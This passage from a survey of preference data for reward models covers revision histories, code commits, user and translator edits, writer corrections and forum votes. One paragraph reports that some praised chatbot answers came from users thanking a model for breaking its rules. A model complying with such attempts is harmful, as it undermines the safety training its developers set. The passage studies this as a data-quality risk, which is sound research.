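Academic revisions are far fewer but better documented. The dataset arXivEdits has about 13,000 sentence pairs from successive versions of scientific papers, with human labels for the action and intention of the edits. Re3 has about 11,600 pairs from F1000Research, a publisher that makes its peer reviews public. The dataset includes the reviews and the authors' responses, in which authors explain what they changed and which criticism prompted it. Few other natural pairs come with such explicit reasons. But authors also want the reviewers' approval, so they may have made some changes that they thought were pointless or even harmful.

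### Why code is better documented

A commit is a saved change to a program's code, usually with a message describing it. In many projects, developers submit commits in a pull request, a proposal that others can review and discuss before they accept, or merge, it. Automated tests may run on the new version. If the change turns out badly, someone can revert it, and the history records that too. These records don't guarantee that a commit improved the code, but they give much more evidence of whether it did than a brief comment on an encyclopedia edit would.

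These records are also valuable because judgements of code are expensive to collect. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare pairs of programs, with three developers per pair. Each judgement took 7.8 minutes on average. The majority verdict scored 84.9% on which program was correct but only 59.7% on which was more secure, largely because the developers rated most security pairs as ties. A maintainer who fixes a vulnerability usually knows things about it that a hired generalist does not.

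### Themis, step by step

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) made the most elaborate use so far of commits as preference data. They wanted reward models that could score code on correctness, speed, memory use, readability (including ease of maintenance) and security.

Paul and colleagues started from a public archive of GitHub, a site where developers share code, and looked for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project. They skipped commits with uninformative messages such as "wip", "stuff" or "yolo". They then used language models to suggest search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection". They trained a classifier for each criterion on the commits these terms retrieved, and used the classifiers to find more. Some of the terms are loose. The list for correctness, for example, includes "feature" and "enhancement", which would turn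 up commits that add something new without correcting anything.

The next filter relies on what other developers did. Paul and colleagues kept a commit only if it belonged to a merged pull request and nobody had reverted it. As evidence of a serious project, they also required at least 15 stars from users, five contributors and ten reported issues.

Paul and colleagues then had several language models examine each remaining change. They told the models that the developer's description might be wrong, and asked them to summarise the change themselves and rate, from 1 to 5, whether it improved the code on the criterion in question and did little else. They used the models' consensus to discard changes with several purposes or no clear one. A change with a single purpose can still shift several concepts. To fix a crash, someone may add a check, an error message and a comment, which make the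 code longer and better documented as well as more correct. The rubric also allows "sporadic" unrelated edits at a rating of 4.

A reward model also needs a prompt, and these commits did not come with one. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer, in a style such as a programming contest problem or a search query. Only the code in these pairs occurs naturally. Because the developer was not answering the request, a new version that handles an unusual input may be what the project needed but look needlessly complicated as an answer to a short, general question.

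The pipeline yielded 126,586 training pairs, a little over a third of a dataset of more than 350,000. About 77,000 other pairs came from a code search dataset, where the worse text is a plausible but wrong search result. In about 55,000, a language model had put bugs into working code, and nearly 38,000 contained synthetic security fixes. Most of the remainder were solutions to programming contests. Because the dataset mixes these sources, its overall results don't show the effect of natural pairs alone.

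### What the Themis results show

Paul and colleagues built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs, and a model scores a point whenever it rates the better program higher. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 91.8% right. Their 8-billion-parameter model got 89.8%, and the best existing reward model they tested got 81.2%.

Their most interesting experiment for natural pairs varied whether the model was given the criterion at issue. In normal training, 65% of the examples came with a description of one criterion, 20% with a list of all of them, and 15% with none. The comparison model, also with 8 billion parameters, was never given a criterion. The table gives the results for both models and the share of benchmark pairs that came from the same commit pipeline as the training data.

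| Criterion | Share of benchmark pairs from the commit pipeline | Accuracy with the criterion named | Accuracy without criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 17% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Speed | 18% | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| Memory use | 87% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Readability | 91% | 86.1% | 82.1% |
| Security | 78% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| All pairs | 39% | 89.8% | 87.9% |

Naming the criterion improves accuracy in every row, though by only 1.9 points on average. It helps most with readability, perhaps because a more readable program need not be better in any other way, so a model that isn't given the criterion has less evidence to judge by. When the normally trained model got all five criteria at test time instead of the relevant one, its accuracy was 88.2%, barely better than with none. Most of the benefit therefore depends on knowing which criterion is relevant at the time of scoring.

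The criteria also remain confounded after all the filtering. Paul and colleagues trained a separate model on the pairs for each criterion. Training on correctness transferred better to the other criteria than training on those criteria transferred to correctness. They attribute this to other improvements frequently coinciding with functional changes.

The second column of the table is a reason for caution about the results for memory use, readability and security, which rest mostly on pairs made from commits. Paul and colleagues took the benchmark commits from different projects and a later period than the training commits, so the models cannot have memorised the answers. But the same kind of search terms, classifiers, model judges and invented requests produced both sets. If this pipeline favours commits that make the code longer or add comments, both sets will have that bias, and a reward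 model that has learned to prefer long, well-commented code will score well.

Two other tests avoid this problem because they use no commits. In one, the model must find fully correct solutions among 40 attempts at a contest problem. In the other, it judges correct and incorrect programs containing changes designed to fool an automatic judge. On both, the 8-billion-parameter Themis model was about level with CodeScaler-8B, an existing reward model. It had beaten CodeScaler-8B by more than ten points on the benchmark. The two tests somewhat favour CodeScaler, because they measure only correctness, which is its speciality. The 32-billion-parameter Themis model did clearly better on the adversarial programs, with 81% to 83% right. There is still little evidence from outside the pipeline for readability and memory use.

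### Rewriting the commit

CodeFavor, Liu and colleagues' method, also starts from commits but does not keep the developers' code. A language model reads the commit message and both versions, explains the change and decides whether it is meaningful. If it is, the model rewrites both versions to emphasise the change and adds an instruction and a criterion. Of 22,469 Python commits, 91.9% passed, yielding 20,641 pairs.

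Rewriting can remove incidental differences from a pair, whereas a filter can only discard the whole pair. But the resulting pair is synthetic, and the model's interpretation of what the commit improved determines how the two programs differ. If the model misunderstood the commit, the pair will clearly reflect that misunderstanding. Accepting nine commits in ten also seems generous, since many commits in real projects do several things at once.

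Liu and colleagues trained four small models on the rewritten commits alone, each in two output formats. The models picked the correct program 48% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did much better on security, at 82% to 97%, although some had been good at this before training. Training on pairs in which a large model corrected a smaller model's code gave somewhat better results on correctness, at 56% to 64%, but there were also twice as many of these pairs. It is hard to say whether the commits or the rewriting caused the weak results on correctness. Bugs in real projects may also look different from wrong answers to the short exercises used in the test.

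Liu and colleagues also found that models were much less accurate when the prompt didn't name the criterion. They trained two models on both kinds of pair and then left the criterion blank at test time. Overall accuracy dropped from 75.7% to 70.6% for one model and from 73.5% to 63.2% for the other. These drops are larger than the difference in *Themis*, but the experiments differ. A model that has learned to rely on a stated criterion will naturally do badly without it, while the comparison model in *Themis* never had one.

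Code comments are an example of a spurious feature. They have no effect on what a program does, so Liu and colleagues normally removed them. When the team left comments in at test time, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% in one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% in the other. The researchers suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing. Anyone who trains on real commits should probably check how often the newer version has more comments.

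### What revisions cannot show

All of these datasets treat the later version as the better one, and no filter removes every exception. If the classifier's 1% estimate for vandalism is right, WikiDocEdits contains about 120,000 edits meant to damage an article. For code, dropping reverted commits removes only the mistakes that somebody noticed and undid. A commit that introduced a subtle security flaw usually stays in the data as an improvement even after someone finds the flaw, because developers often fix it with a new commit instead of reverting the old one.

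When editors disagree, the order of the versions may show only who was more persistent. *Mind Your POV* (2018) studies 7,464 Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as being in dispute over neutrality, with 2.7 million revisions in total, or about 360 each. Suppose that in one such article, editors change a sentence from version A to version B four times and back again three times. If every later version is labelled as better, B wins four of the seven comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model would give it a lead of about 0.29, the logarithm of 4/3. B has that lead because its supporters made the last edit, which is not evidence that B is more neutral. A dataset that included only one of the seven edits would show a clear preference for whichever version that edit introduced.

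Complete histories make such cases easier to find. Wikipedia stores a hash, a short code computed from the text, for each version, so a repeated hash means that someone restored an earlier version exactly. Finding partial reversals requires comparing the texts. One can then drop the disputed passages, or keep only the reversals of vandalism, as in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*.

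Keeping the whole sequence of revisions also preserves context that a single pair loses, since the reason for an edit sometimes lies in the edits before it. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (Reid and Neubig, 2022) collected 2.5 million successive edits from Wikipedia and 2.3 million from Python projects, along with the editors' summaries and commit messages. Its model predicted the next edit better when it could see earlier edits as well as the current text, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts) up to 11.3% lower.

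The most serious gap is probably the faults that nobody fixed, because they produce no pairs. If no editor notices that an article omits one side of a controversy, its revision history contains no example of correcting the omission.

How often people make a type of edit depends not only on how much they care about the fault, but also on how common it is, how easy it is to notice and how much work it takes to fix. A classifier labeled 57% of the edits in WikiDocEdits as changes to grammar, style, formatting or tone, and under 2% as updates to facts. These shares are unlikely to reflect how much readers care about each kind of fault, since anyone can fix a misspelled name in a few seconds, while checking a date of marriage may take an afternoon in an archive. Someone who corrects a machine's draft before sending it also has a reason to read the whole text, whereas a passing Wikipedia editor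 may have read only the sentence with the typo.

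## Choosing a source: corrections of machine output

Users correct a writing assistant's draft for their own purposes, and the software can store both versions without interrupting them. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra and colleagues contrast these users with paid annotators, who have no use for the answers they compare and whose work usually needs checking.

### One edit, three signals

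When someone edits a model's draft, the edited text gives a learner a target, an example of what the model should have written. The draft and the edited text also form a preference pair, with the edited text preferred. The amount of editing roughly measures how far the draft fell short. Misra and colleagues calculate this amount as edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the edited text.

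Each signal has its own training objective. Let y be the draft, y′ the edited text, π(y) the probability that the model in training gives to y in response to the user's request, and π₀(y) the probability that the original model gave it. Learning from the target is ordinary fine-tuning, which maximises the average of

log π(y′)

Learning from the preference maximises the average of

log σ(β · [log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)) − log(π(y)/π₀(y))])

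where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is the Bradley-Terry loss again, except that a text's score is how much more probable training has made it, so there is no separate reward model. Learning from the cost takes two steps. A second model, f, learns to predict the edit distance from the draft. Reinforcement learning then trains the writing model to produce drafts that minimise the average of

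f(y) + β · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The last term keeps the model close to the original.

Fine-tuning on the target treats every word the user left unchanged as correct, including any the user never read, while in the preference objective the words shared by both texts largely cancel out. The edit distance does not identify which words were wrong or how serious the errors were. Changing "now" to "not" in a set of medical instructions counts as one replacement, and so does changing "glad" to "happy".

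### What the preference objective assumes about users

In most preference data, a model wrote both texts independently and a person then compared them. Here the user wrote one text by changing the other, so it isn't obvious that the Bradley-Terry model applies. Misra and colleagues show that it does if users satisfy what they call the balance equation. Let π\* be the ideal model, which favours texts that need little editing but stays close to the original model. For any two texts A and B,

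(chance that a user shown A turns it into B) / (chance that a user shown B turns it into A) = π\*(B)/π\*(A)

If the ideal model is three times as likely to write B as A, users turn A into B three times as readily as they turn B into A. The two texts can become a pair in either of two ways: the original model wrote A and the user changed it to B, or the reverse. Dividing the probability of the first by the total, and using the balance equation, gives

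chance that B is the edited version = σ([c(A) − c(B)]/β)

where c is the amount of editing a text would get on average. The original model's own probabilities for A and B cancel out. What remains is a Bradley-Terry model in which a text scores higher the less editing it needs.

The assumption allows users to sometimes make a text worse, but only in the right proportion. It fails if one kind of edit is easier than another. Deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing a good one may take ten minutes, so users may often cut a long draft and seldom extend a short one, even if they would have liked the longer version just as much. A learner would then wrongly infer that users prefer shorter texts.

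### When each signal works best

According to the theory, fine-tuning on the target does well if users usually produce the ideal text. If a user has at least a 30% chance of doing so from any draft, the edited texts are, on average, at most 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. A model that imitated the edited texts perfectly could still be that far away, and more edits of the same kind would not help. Preference training avoids this limit because it only requires each edit to be an improvement, but it needs pairs that cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. Learning from the amount of editing is most efficient when the other two methods do badly, the original model already gives reasonable probability to near-ideal answers, and the amount of editing depends on the draft in a simple way.

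Misra and colleagues tested the first two objectives, and combinations of them, on summaries and emails. They did not try the cost objective because it was hard to implement. A small Llama model wrote the drafts. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the users. It received a hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief", and edited the drafts to fit. A thorough editor applied the whole list every time, and a partial editor applied a random part of it. The table shows how much editing the trained models' drafts needed from a thorough editor, measured as edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

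| Training | Summaries, thorough editor in training | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target only | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference only | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

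As predicted, fine-tuning on the target works less well when edits are partial, and on summaries it then achieves almost nothing. Preference training handles partial edits better, but on summaries with a thorough editor it made the model worse. Models trained on preferences also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetitions. Adding the two losses together worked very well on summaries but not on emails with a partial editor. Someone with real logs should probably train models in several ways and compare them on new edits, which the method in the last row does roughly automatically.

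Unlike real users, who skim, make mistakes and change their minds, the simulated editors always read the whole draft and made only edits that served a preference on the list. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of edits to clinical documentation, criticises earlier work for relying on simulated edits not informed by how real users edit. It also warns against assuming that every edit by a clinician is suitable as ground truth. The numbers in the table are therefore better evidence about incomplete edits than about careless ones.

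### Translators' post-edits

Translators often correct a machine translation before publishing it, which is known as post-editing. Usually only the corrected text is kept. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argued for keeping the draft too. People who compare two finished translations have to weigh fluency, faithfulness, formality and terminology against each other, and their choices are not very reliable. A post-editor writes the corrected text to improve on the draft, so they don't have to make this comparison.

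The study used 7,000 English-German and 9,290 English-Russian examples from public competitions in automatic post-editing. The Russian examples came from work on translating Microsoft Office, so they seem to be naturally occurring. The German examples are corrected translations of Wikipedia sentences, which may well have been commissioned for the competition.

Berger and colleagues first measured how often an existing multilingual model, TowerBase, gave the post-edit a higher average probability per token (a word or part of a word) than the draft, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They left out drafts that the translator had not changed.

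| Training | Post-edit more probable, German | Post-edit more probable, Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Fine-tuning on post-edits | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Preference training | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then both losses together | 69.3% | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning on the post-edits barely changed the model's preference for them over the faulty drafts, because it also raised the probability of the drafts. The model never saw the drafts in training, but they share most of their words with the post-edits. For Russian, the probability of the drafts rose more than that of the post-edits, so the preference fell slightly. Training on corrections may therefore do little to remove a particular fault when the fault is a small part of an otherwise good text.

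Preference training widened the gap between the model's scores for the draft and the corrected text. Berger and colleagues chose a variant that aims for a fixed gap, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no best finite solution when the corrected text always wins, as the worked example showed. The gains for German held up on new sentences, but those for Russian were statistically clear only on the training data. Even the best model gave the draft the higher probability in about three in ten pairs. Some of those edits may follow a client's conventions, which nobody could guess from the sentence alone.

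Others have since reused post-edits in this way. *CAPO* (2025) turned two existing collections into preference pairs in several languages. But post-edits are in short supply. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) found that its collections for language pairs other than English-German were too small to train on.

Post-edits also go out of date, since one that improved on an old draft may not be better than what a current model would write. *StalePO* (2026) measured how much rewording separates English-Hindi post-edits from two machine translations. The rate was lower for the old draft that the translators had corrected (0.43) than for a newer model's output (0.52), because translators edit a draft rather than start afresh. If researchers use the post-edits as reference translations, a better translation can get a worse score for departing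 from the old system's wording.

### Professional writers' edits

LAMP is a collection of machine-written paragraphs and the corrections that professionals were asked to make to them. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit paragraphs, mostly literary fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The first release had 1,057 pairs with 8,035 separate edits, and the collection later grew to 1,282 pairs.

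LAMP records a reason for every edit, which natural pairs seldom do. The writers chose each reason from seven categories, which the researchers had derived from an earlier round of free comments. The most common were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and cliché (17%). But each paragraph has about eight edits, so a pair of whole paragraphs mixes several reasons. Some edits also change the content. One writer replaced "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them" with a plainer phrase and a new fact about the character's boyfriend.

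Professional writers don't agree very closely about what needs fixing. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about six. The overlap between the passages they chose was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when the type of problem also had to match. Two writers marked a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", one as a cliché and the other as unnecessary.

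The writers agreed more about the results. Twelve of them ranked versions of paragraphs they had not worked on, without knowing which was which. They put the version edited by a writer first 65% of the time, and the unedited draft last 60% of the time. It is therefore fairly safe to treat the edited version in each pair as the better one, at least by the taste of writers with this training.

### Does the reward model recognise quality or human authorship?

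In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 of the LAMP pairs, using both the ranking of the texts and the writers' scores from 1 to 10. The best model chose the better text 74.3% of the time, averaged over five sets of comparisons.

A model trained on these pairs could do well just by detecting signs of human authorship, without learning anything else about good writing, because in every pair a machine wrote the worse text and a person had worked on the better one. Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on the same comparisons, counting the text that looked less machine-written as the better one. The detector does not measure quality, so its results show how well authorship alone predicts the better text.

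| Comparisons | What they contain | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human against machine | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Human against machine, and machine against machine | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test pairs | Drafts, writers' edits and machine edits | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Human against human | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Machine against machine, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
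| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The detector's average is 15 points better than guessing and the reward model's is 24, so authorship could account for well over half of the headline result. Without Synthetic Mirror, where the detector makes no mistakes, the reward model's average falls to 68% and the detector's to 56%.

The ability to tell human from machine writing can't explain the result on Style Mimic, which compares passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students. The best reward model does much better there than the detector. However, seven other reward models trained on LAMP, all built on Llama 3.1, scored between 36% and 54% on the same passages, and OpenAI's o1 scored 69% without seeing the writers' corrections. It is therefore hard to say how much of the best model's success comes from those corrections. On LM Arena, where members of the public had compared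 two machine answers, the best model did no better than guessing.

A second experiment offers better evidence. A language model trained on the LAMP edits produced 20 revisions of each of 100 machine-written drafts, and the reward model picked the best revision of each draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the chosen revision and a random revision, all machine-written. The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. The chosen revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft.

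The reward model has evidently learned something that experienced writers care about. But it may partly be favoring text that resembles human writing, since even machine-written texts vary in how machine-like they sound. One could test this by running the detector on the same revisions and checking whether the reward model still predicts the writers' choices among texts with similar detector scores. A similar check for length would be useful, because large deletions in LAMP are more than twice as common as large insertions.

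### Breaking a correction into steps

Dividing a correction that makes eight changes into eight smaller corrections can go wrong, and an early attempt shows one way. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to teach a model to repair text that violates human values. They used datasets that pair an unacceptable response with an acceptable one, such as an immoral and a moral action in the same situation. An algorithm found the minimal series of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the first into the second, and the model learned to generate that series along with the result.

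The method worked well for its time. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated its improvement in alignment at 4.85 to 5.57 across three datasets, compared with 3.06 to 4.20 for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model almost four times as large. But an algorithm generated the edits, and no person had made them. Its steps depend on the weight assigned to each operation, and the researchers varied the weights to get several sequences of edits for each pair. The intermediate texts may be neither grammatical nor any more moral than the original, so only the first and last texts are evidence of what anyone values.

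More recently, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked in a model's answers and give reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. The complete answers before and after each rewrite form a pair, and ideally they differ only in one respect that an annotator had complained about. The 277 original answers yielded 1,303 rewriting steps. These pairs are synthetic but guided by human feedback, and they come closer to single-concept pairs than most corrections do.

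Human judges compared models trained on different kinds of pair, and their judgments were converted to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained on the steps was rated 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on ordinary choices between two answers, so the first would be expected to win about 73% of comparisons between them. Marking passages took annotators only 9% longer than choosing between the answers.

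Most of the gain remains without the division into steps. Pairing each original answer with its complete rewrite gave 1612, and the difference from 1634 is not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an intermediate answer may be worse than the one before it, because half of it follows the new style and half the old. The experiment is better evidence for collecting specific complaints than for splitting the repairs.

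### Corrections made in conversation

Chatbot users seldom edit an answer directly. More often they reply by rephrasing the request, saying that something is wrong, explaining how to fix it or asking for a missing detail. The answers before and after the user's reply form a natural pair, but the second is not reliably better. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, scored both answers with a reward model that could see the user's reply. The second answer scored higher 58% of the time in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people test models, and 74% of the time in WildChat, where people mostly used a chatbot for their own tasks.

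Liu and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint, one with the complaint in view and one from the original request alone. On the LMSYS data, the answer that used the complaint won only 48% of the comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not. The 19% comes from a rather harsh test, since the reward model was scoring without the user's second message. The 48% is more worrying because the reward model had that message.

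They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers. In three of four cases, models trained on answers that used the complaints scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, than models trained on answers written from scratch. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.9 out of 10 instead of 6.4, and Mistral scored 6.3 instead of 5.8. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaints lowered scores in all four cases, at most from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

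In the LMSYS chats, requests that led to praise were lower in quality than average and slightly more toxic. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its rules and thanked it when it did. Training on praised answers without checking them would therefore reward some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to remove.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), who also wrote the 2024 paper on extracting feedback from chats, reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that model judges miss its benefits. Their first experiment starts from 500 difficult requests with good answers. A model planted four kinds of error in each answer, producing 2,000 damaged answers. In one, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deletes every user's account and not only the inactive ones. Other models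 then tried to improve the damaged answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. A second experiment used 1,000 complaints from real chats.

| Data | Model improving the answer | Problem solved without the complaint | Problem solved with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real chats | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
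| Real chats | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even a bare statement that something was wrong improved results on the planted errors by 3 to 10 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the better answer in cases where only the one written with the complaint had solved the problem. On the real chats, it picked the right answer in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so these figures should not be compared with 50%, but they are still poor. The judge seems to do poorly on the same problems that the improving models could not solve alone, and to favor better style.

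The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong. The evidence from real chats is less convincing because "solved" there means that another model rated the new answer as addressing the complaint, and an answer written with knowledge of the complaint tends to address it. Human judgments agreed well with that model's ratings on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) but poorly on real chats (0.24).

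The reply considerably weakens the 48% result, which depends on an automatic scorer. It does less to explain the losses on WildBench, because the same model judged both benchmarks, and a general bias against feedback would not obviously produce gains on one and losses on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the improved answers, so it is still unknown whether better judges would reverse the training result.

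They also removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan. A model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints would apply to anyone asking the same question. The same filtering probably makes sense for training a general assistant, but the removed complaints may be more valuable than the rest for training a personal one.

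### The drafts that nobody corrected

As with revisions, users fix only what they notice and care about. In the post-editing data, translators left 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. Translators are supposed to read every sentence, but an ordinary user may leave a draft unedited because it is good, because they sent it without reading it, or because it was so bad that they wrote their own version elsewhere.

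None of the three training objectives handles unedited drafts well. Fine-tuning on the target teaches the model to repeat the draft. Preference training gets no signal, because the two texts are identical. The edit-distance objective gives the draft the best possible score, zero, even if the user abandoned it as unusable. Logs of whether someone opened, sent or deleted a draft can distinguish some of the reasons it went unedited, but they can't show whether the person read it carefully.

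Errors that sound right are the hardest to catch, so a log of users' corrections can underrepresent them. Suppose that 100 drafts contain an obvious error and another 100 contain a persuasive one, and that users correct 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the persuasive ones. The log then has nine times as many corrections of obvious errors as of persuasive ones, although both kinds were equally common. It also includes the 90 uncorrected persuasive errors, stored as drafts that needed no changes. A model trained on this log may stop making obvious errors but keep making most of the persuasive ones. Its drafts will need less editing, which will look like progress, and users who rarely find a mistake may start to read less carefully.

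## Votes, acceptances and choices between two texts

A revision or correction usually records one person's judgement. Forum votes combine the judgements of many readers about texts by different authors.

On the Stack Exchange site for the typesetting system TeX, someone asked how to make the minted package colour the names of their own C++ types. One user suggested adding the names to the source code of Pygments, the program that minted relies on, but warned that every computer used to produce the document would need the change and that updates could break it. This answer got 14 votes. Another user suggested, in one sentence with a link, writing an extended version of Pygments' C++ component. That answer got 4 votes, though it is arguably the cleaner solution because it does not modify Pygments itself.

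*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of its training data, with the first answer preferred. The second answer begins "Another (obvious) solution", so its author probably posted it later, when fewer people were reading. It may have lost because it was late or short, or because readers liked the other answer's frank list of drawbacks.

### From votes to pairs

To make such pairs, Wang and colleagues took two random answers to the same question that had different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with more as better. They discarded a lot of data because most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer and many answers have no votes, but about 15 million pairs remained.

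The person who asked can also accept one answer. That is a single judgement, but it comes from someone who has the problem and may have tried the solution. Wang and colleagues count an acceptance as one extra vote. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues usually give it more weight. They score an answer as

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if accepted

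and pair only answers with different scores. On this scale, an acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. Suppose an accepted answer has 7 votes and another answer has 10. By the first method the other answer wins by 10 to 8, and by the second the accepted answer wins by 4 to 3. The rounding also removes many narrow leads. Answers with 100 and 120 votes both score 7, so they can't form a pair.

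### What moves votes besides quality

An early answer has more time to collect votes. If the site shows popular answers first, more people read them and their lead grows. Readers can also see an answer's score before they vote, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely.

Readers can usually also see who wrote an answer, and may trust a well-known contributor. A reward model can learn to favor such contributors if their names are in its training text. Askell and colleagues kept authors' aliases in their Reddit data, so their model could in principle have learned which authors were popular.

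Longer answers get slightly more votes on Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because longer answers took more effort to write and may be better. If so, length is partly a sign of quality, which makes it harder to decide how much of its effect on votes to remove.

Votes can also reflect a community's tastes. Another of Wang and colleagues' training pairs comes from the physics site, where someone asked whether a non-rotating planet could circle a sun as the moon circles the Earth, and whether it would have gravity. The answer with 4 votes is short and clear, and explains that anything with mass has gravity. The answer with no votes is long and rambling, and ends with an apology for the writer's English, but it discusses how a planet can come to keep one face towards its star, which is arguably what the question was about. A model trained on this pair could learn to favour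 concise answers, or to rate answers from people who write imperfect English as bad.

### Controlling for posting time

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, removes one of these influences by design. It has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 of Reddit's topic forums, or subreddits, such as those for cooking and legal advice. A pair qualifies only if the comment with the higher score was posted no earlier than the other one. (One line of the dataset's documentation has this rule backwards, but the introduction and the data fields agree on this version.)

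Suppose that 1,000 people read an early comment and 400 read a later one. If 5% of readers upvote the early comment and 10% upvote the later one, the early comment wins by 50 votes to 40, although readers liked it less. SHP would leave this pair out because the early comment won. If 15% upvoted the later comment instead, it would win by 60 to 50, and SHP could include the pair. This rule prevents a head start from deciding the label, but it also excludes every pair in which the early comment won because it was better.

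The rule also makes the later comment almost always the preferred one. Phrases that show a comment came late, such as "as others have said", will therefore tend to predict the better text in SHP. In pairs chosen by votes alone, where late answers are at a disadvantage, the same phrases probably predict the worse text. Anyone who uses either kind of data could search for such phrases.

The rule does not correct for herding, length or taste. Stanford's documentation adds that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. It names the history subreddit as an exception on factuality, because its moderators are strict and expect citations.

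Developers disagree about how large a lead should be. Stanford suggests using only pairs in which one comment scores at least twice as high as the other, and at most five pairs per post. On the cooking subreddit, this improved predictions for test pairs with fairly close scores. *LitBench* (2025), a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, excludes pairs where the gap is less than a quarter of the winner's votes. *VPO* (2024) instead uses the two scores to set a target probability for each preference, so a narrow lead counts as weak evidence.

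Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote lead made little difference. They trained separate models on pairs with leads of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes, and no model was consistently best across five benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because Stanford tested how well a model predicts other votes in the same community, while Wang and colleagues used outside benchmarks. A clear lead may make votes easier to predict without making them a better guide to what other people want.

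An answer can appear in several pairs, so the data should be split by question before pairing to keep test answers out of the training set. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) does this with explanations from SHP, where 17,096 answers to 3,786 questions form 18,013 training pairs. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* is a larger successor to SHP that includes Stack Exchange.

### What upvotes alone miss

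Almost every answer on a forum is at least on topic, so pairs of answers to the same question give a learner little evidence that an off-topic answer is bad. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tried to fill this and other gaps. They started with votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and added pairs built to follow five principles, which they called axioms:

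| Principle | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a similar question |
| Grounding | ChatGPT's answer with search results | ChatGPT's answer without them |
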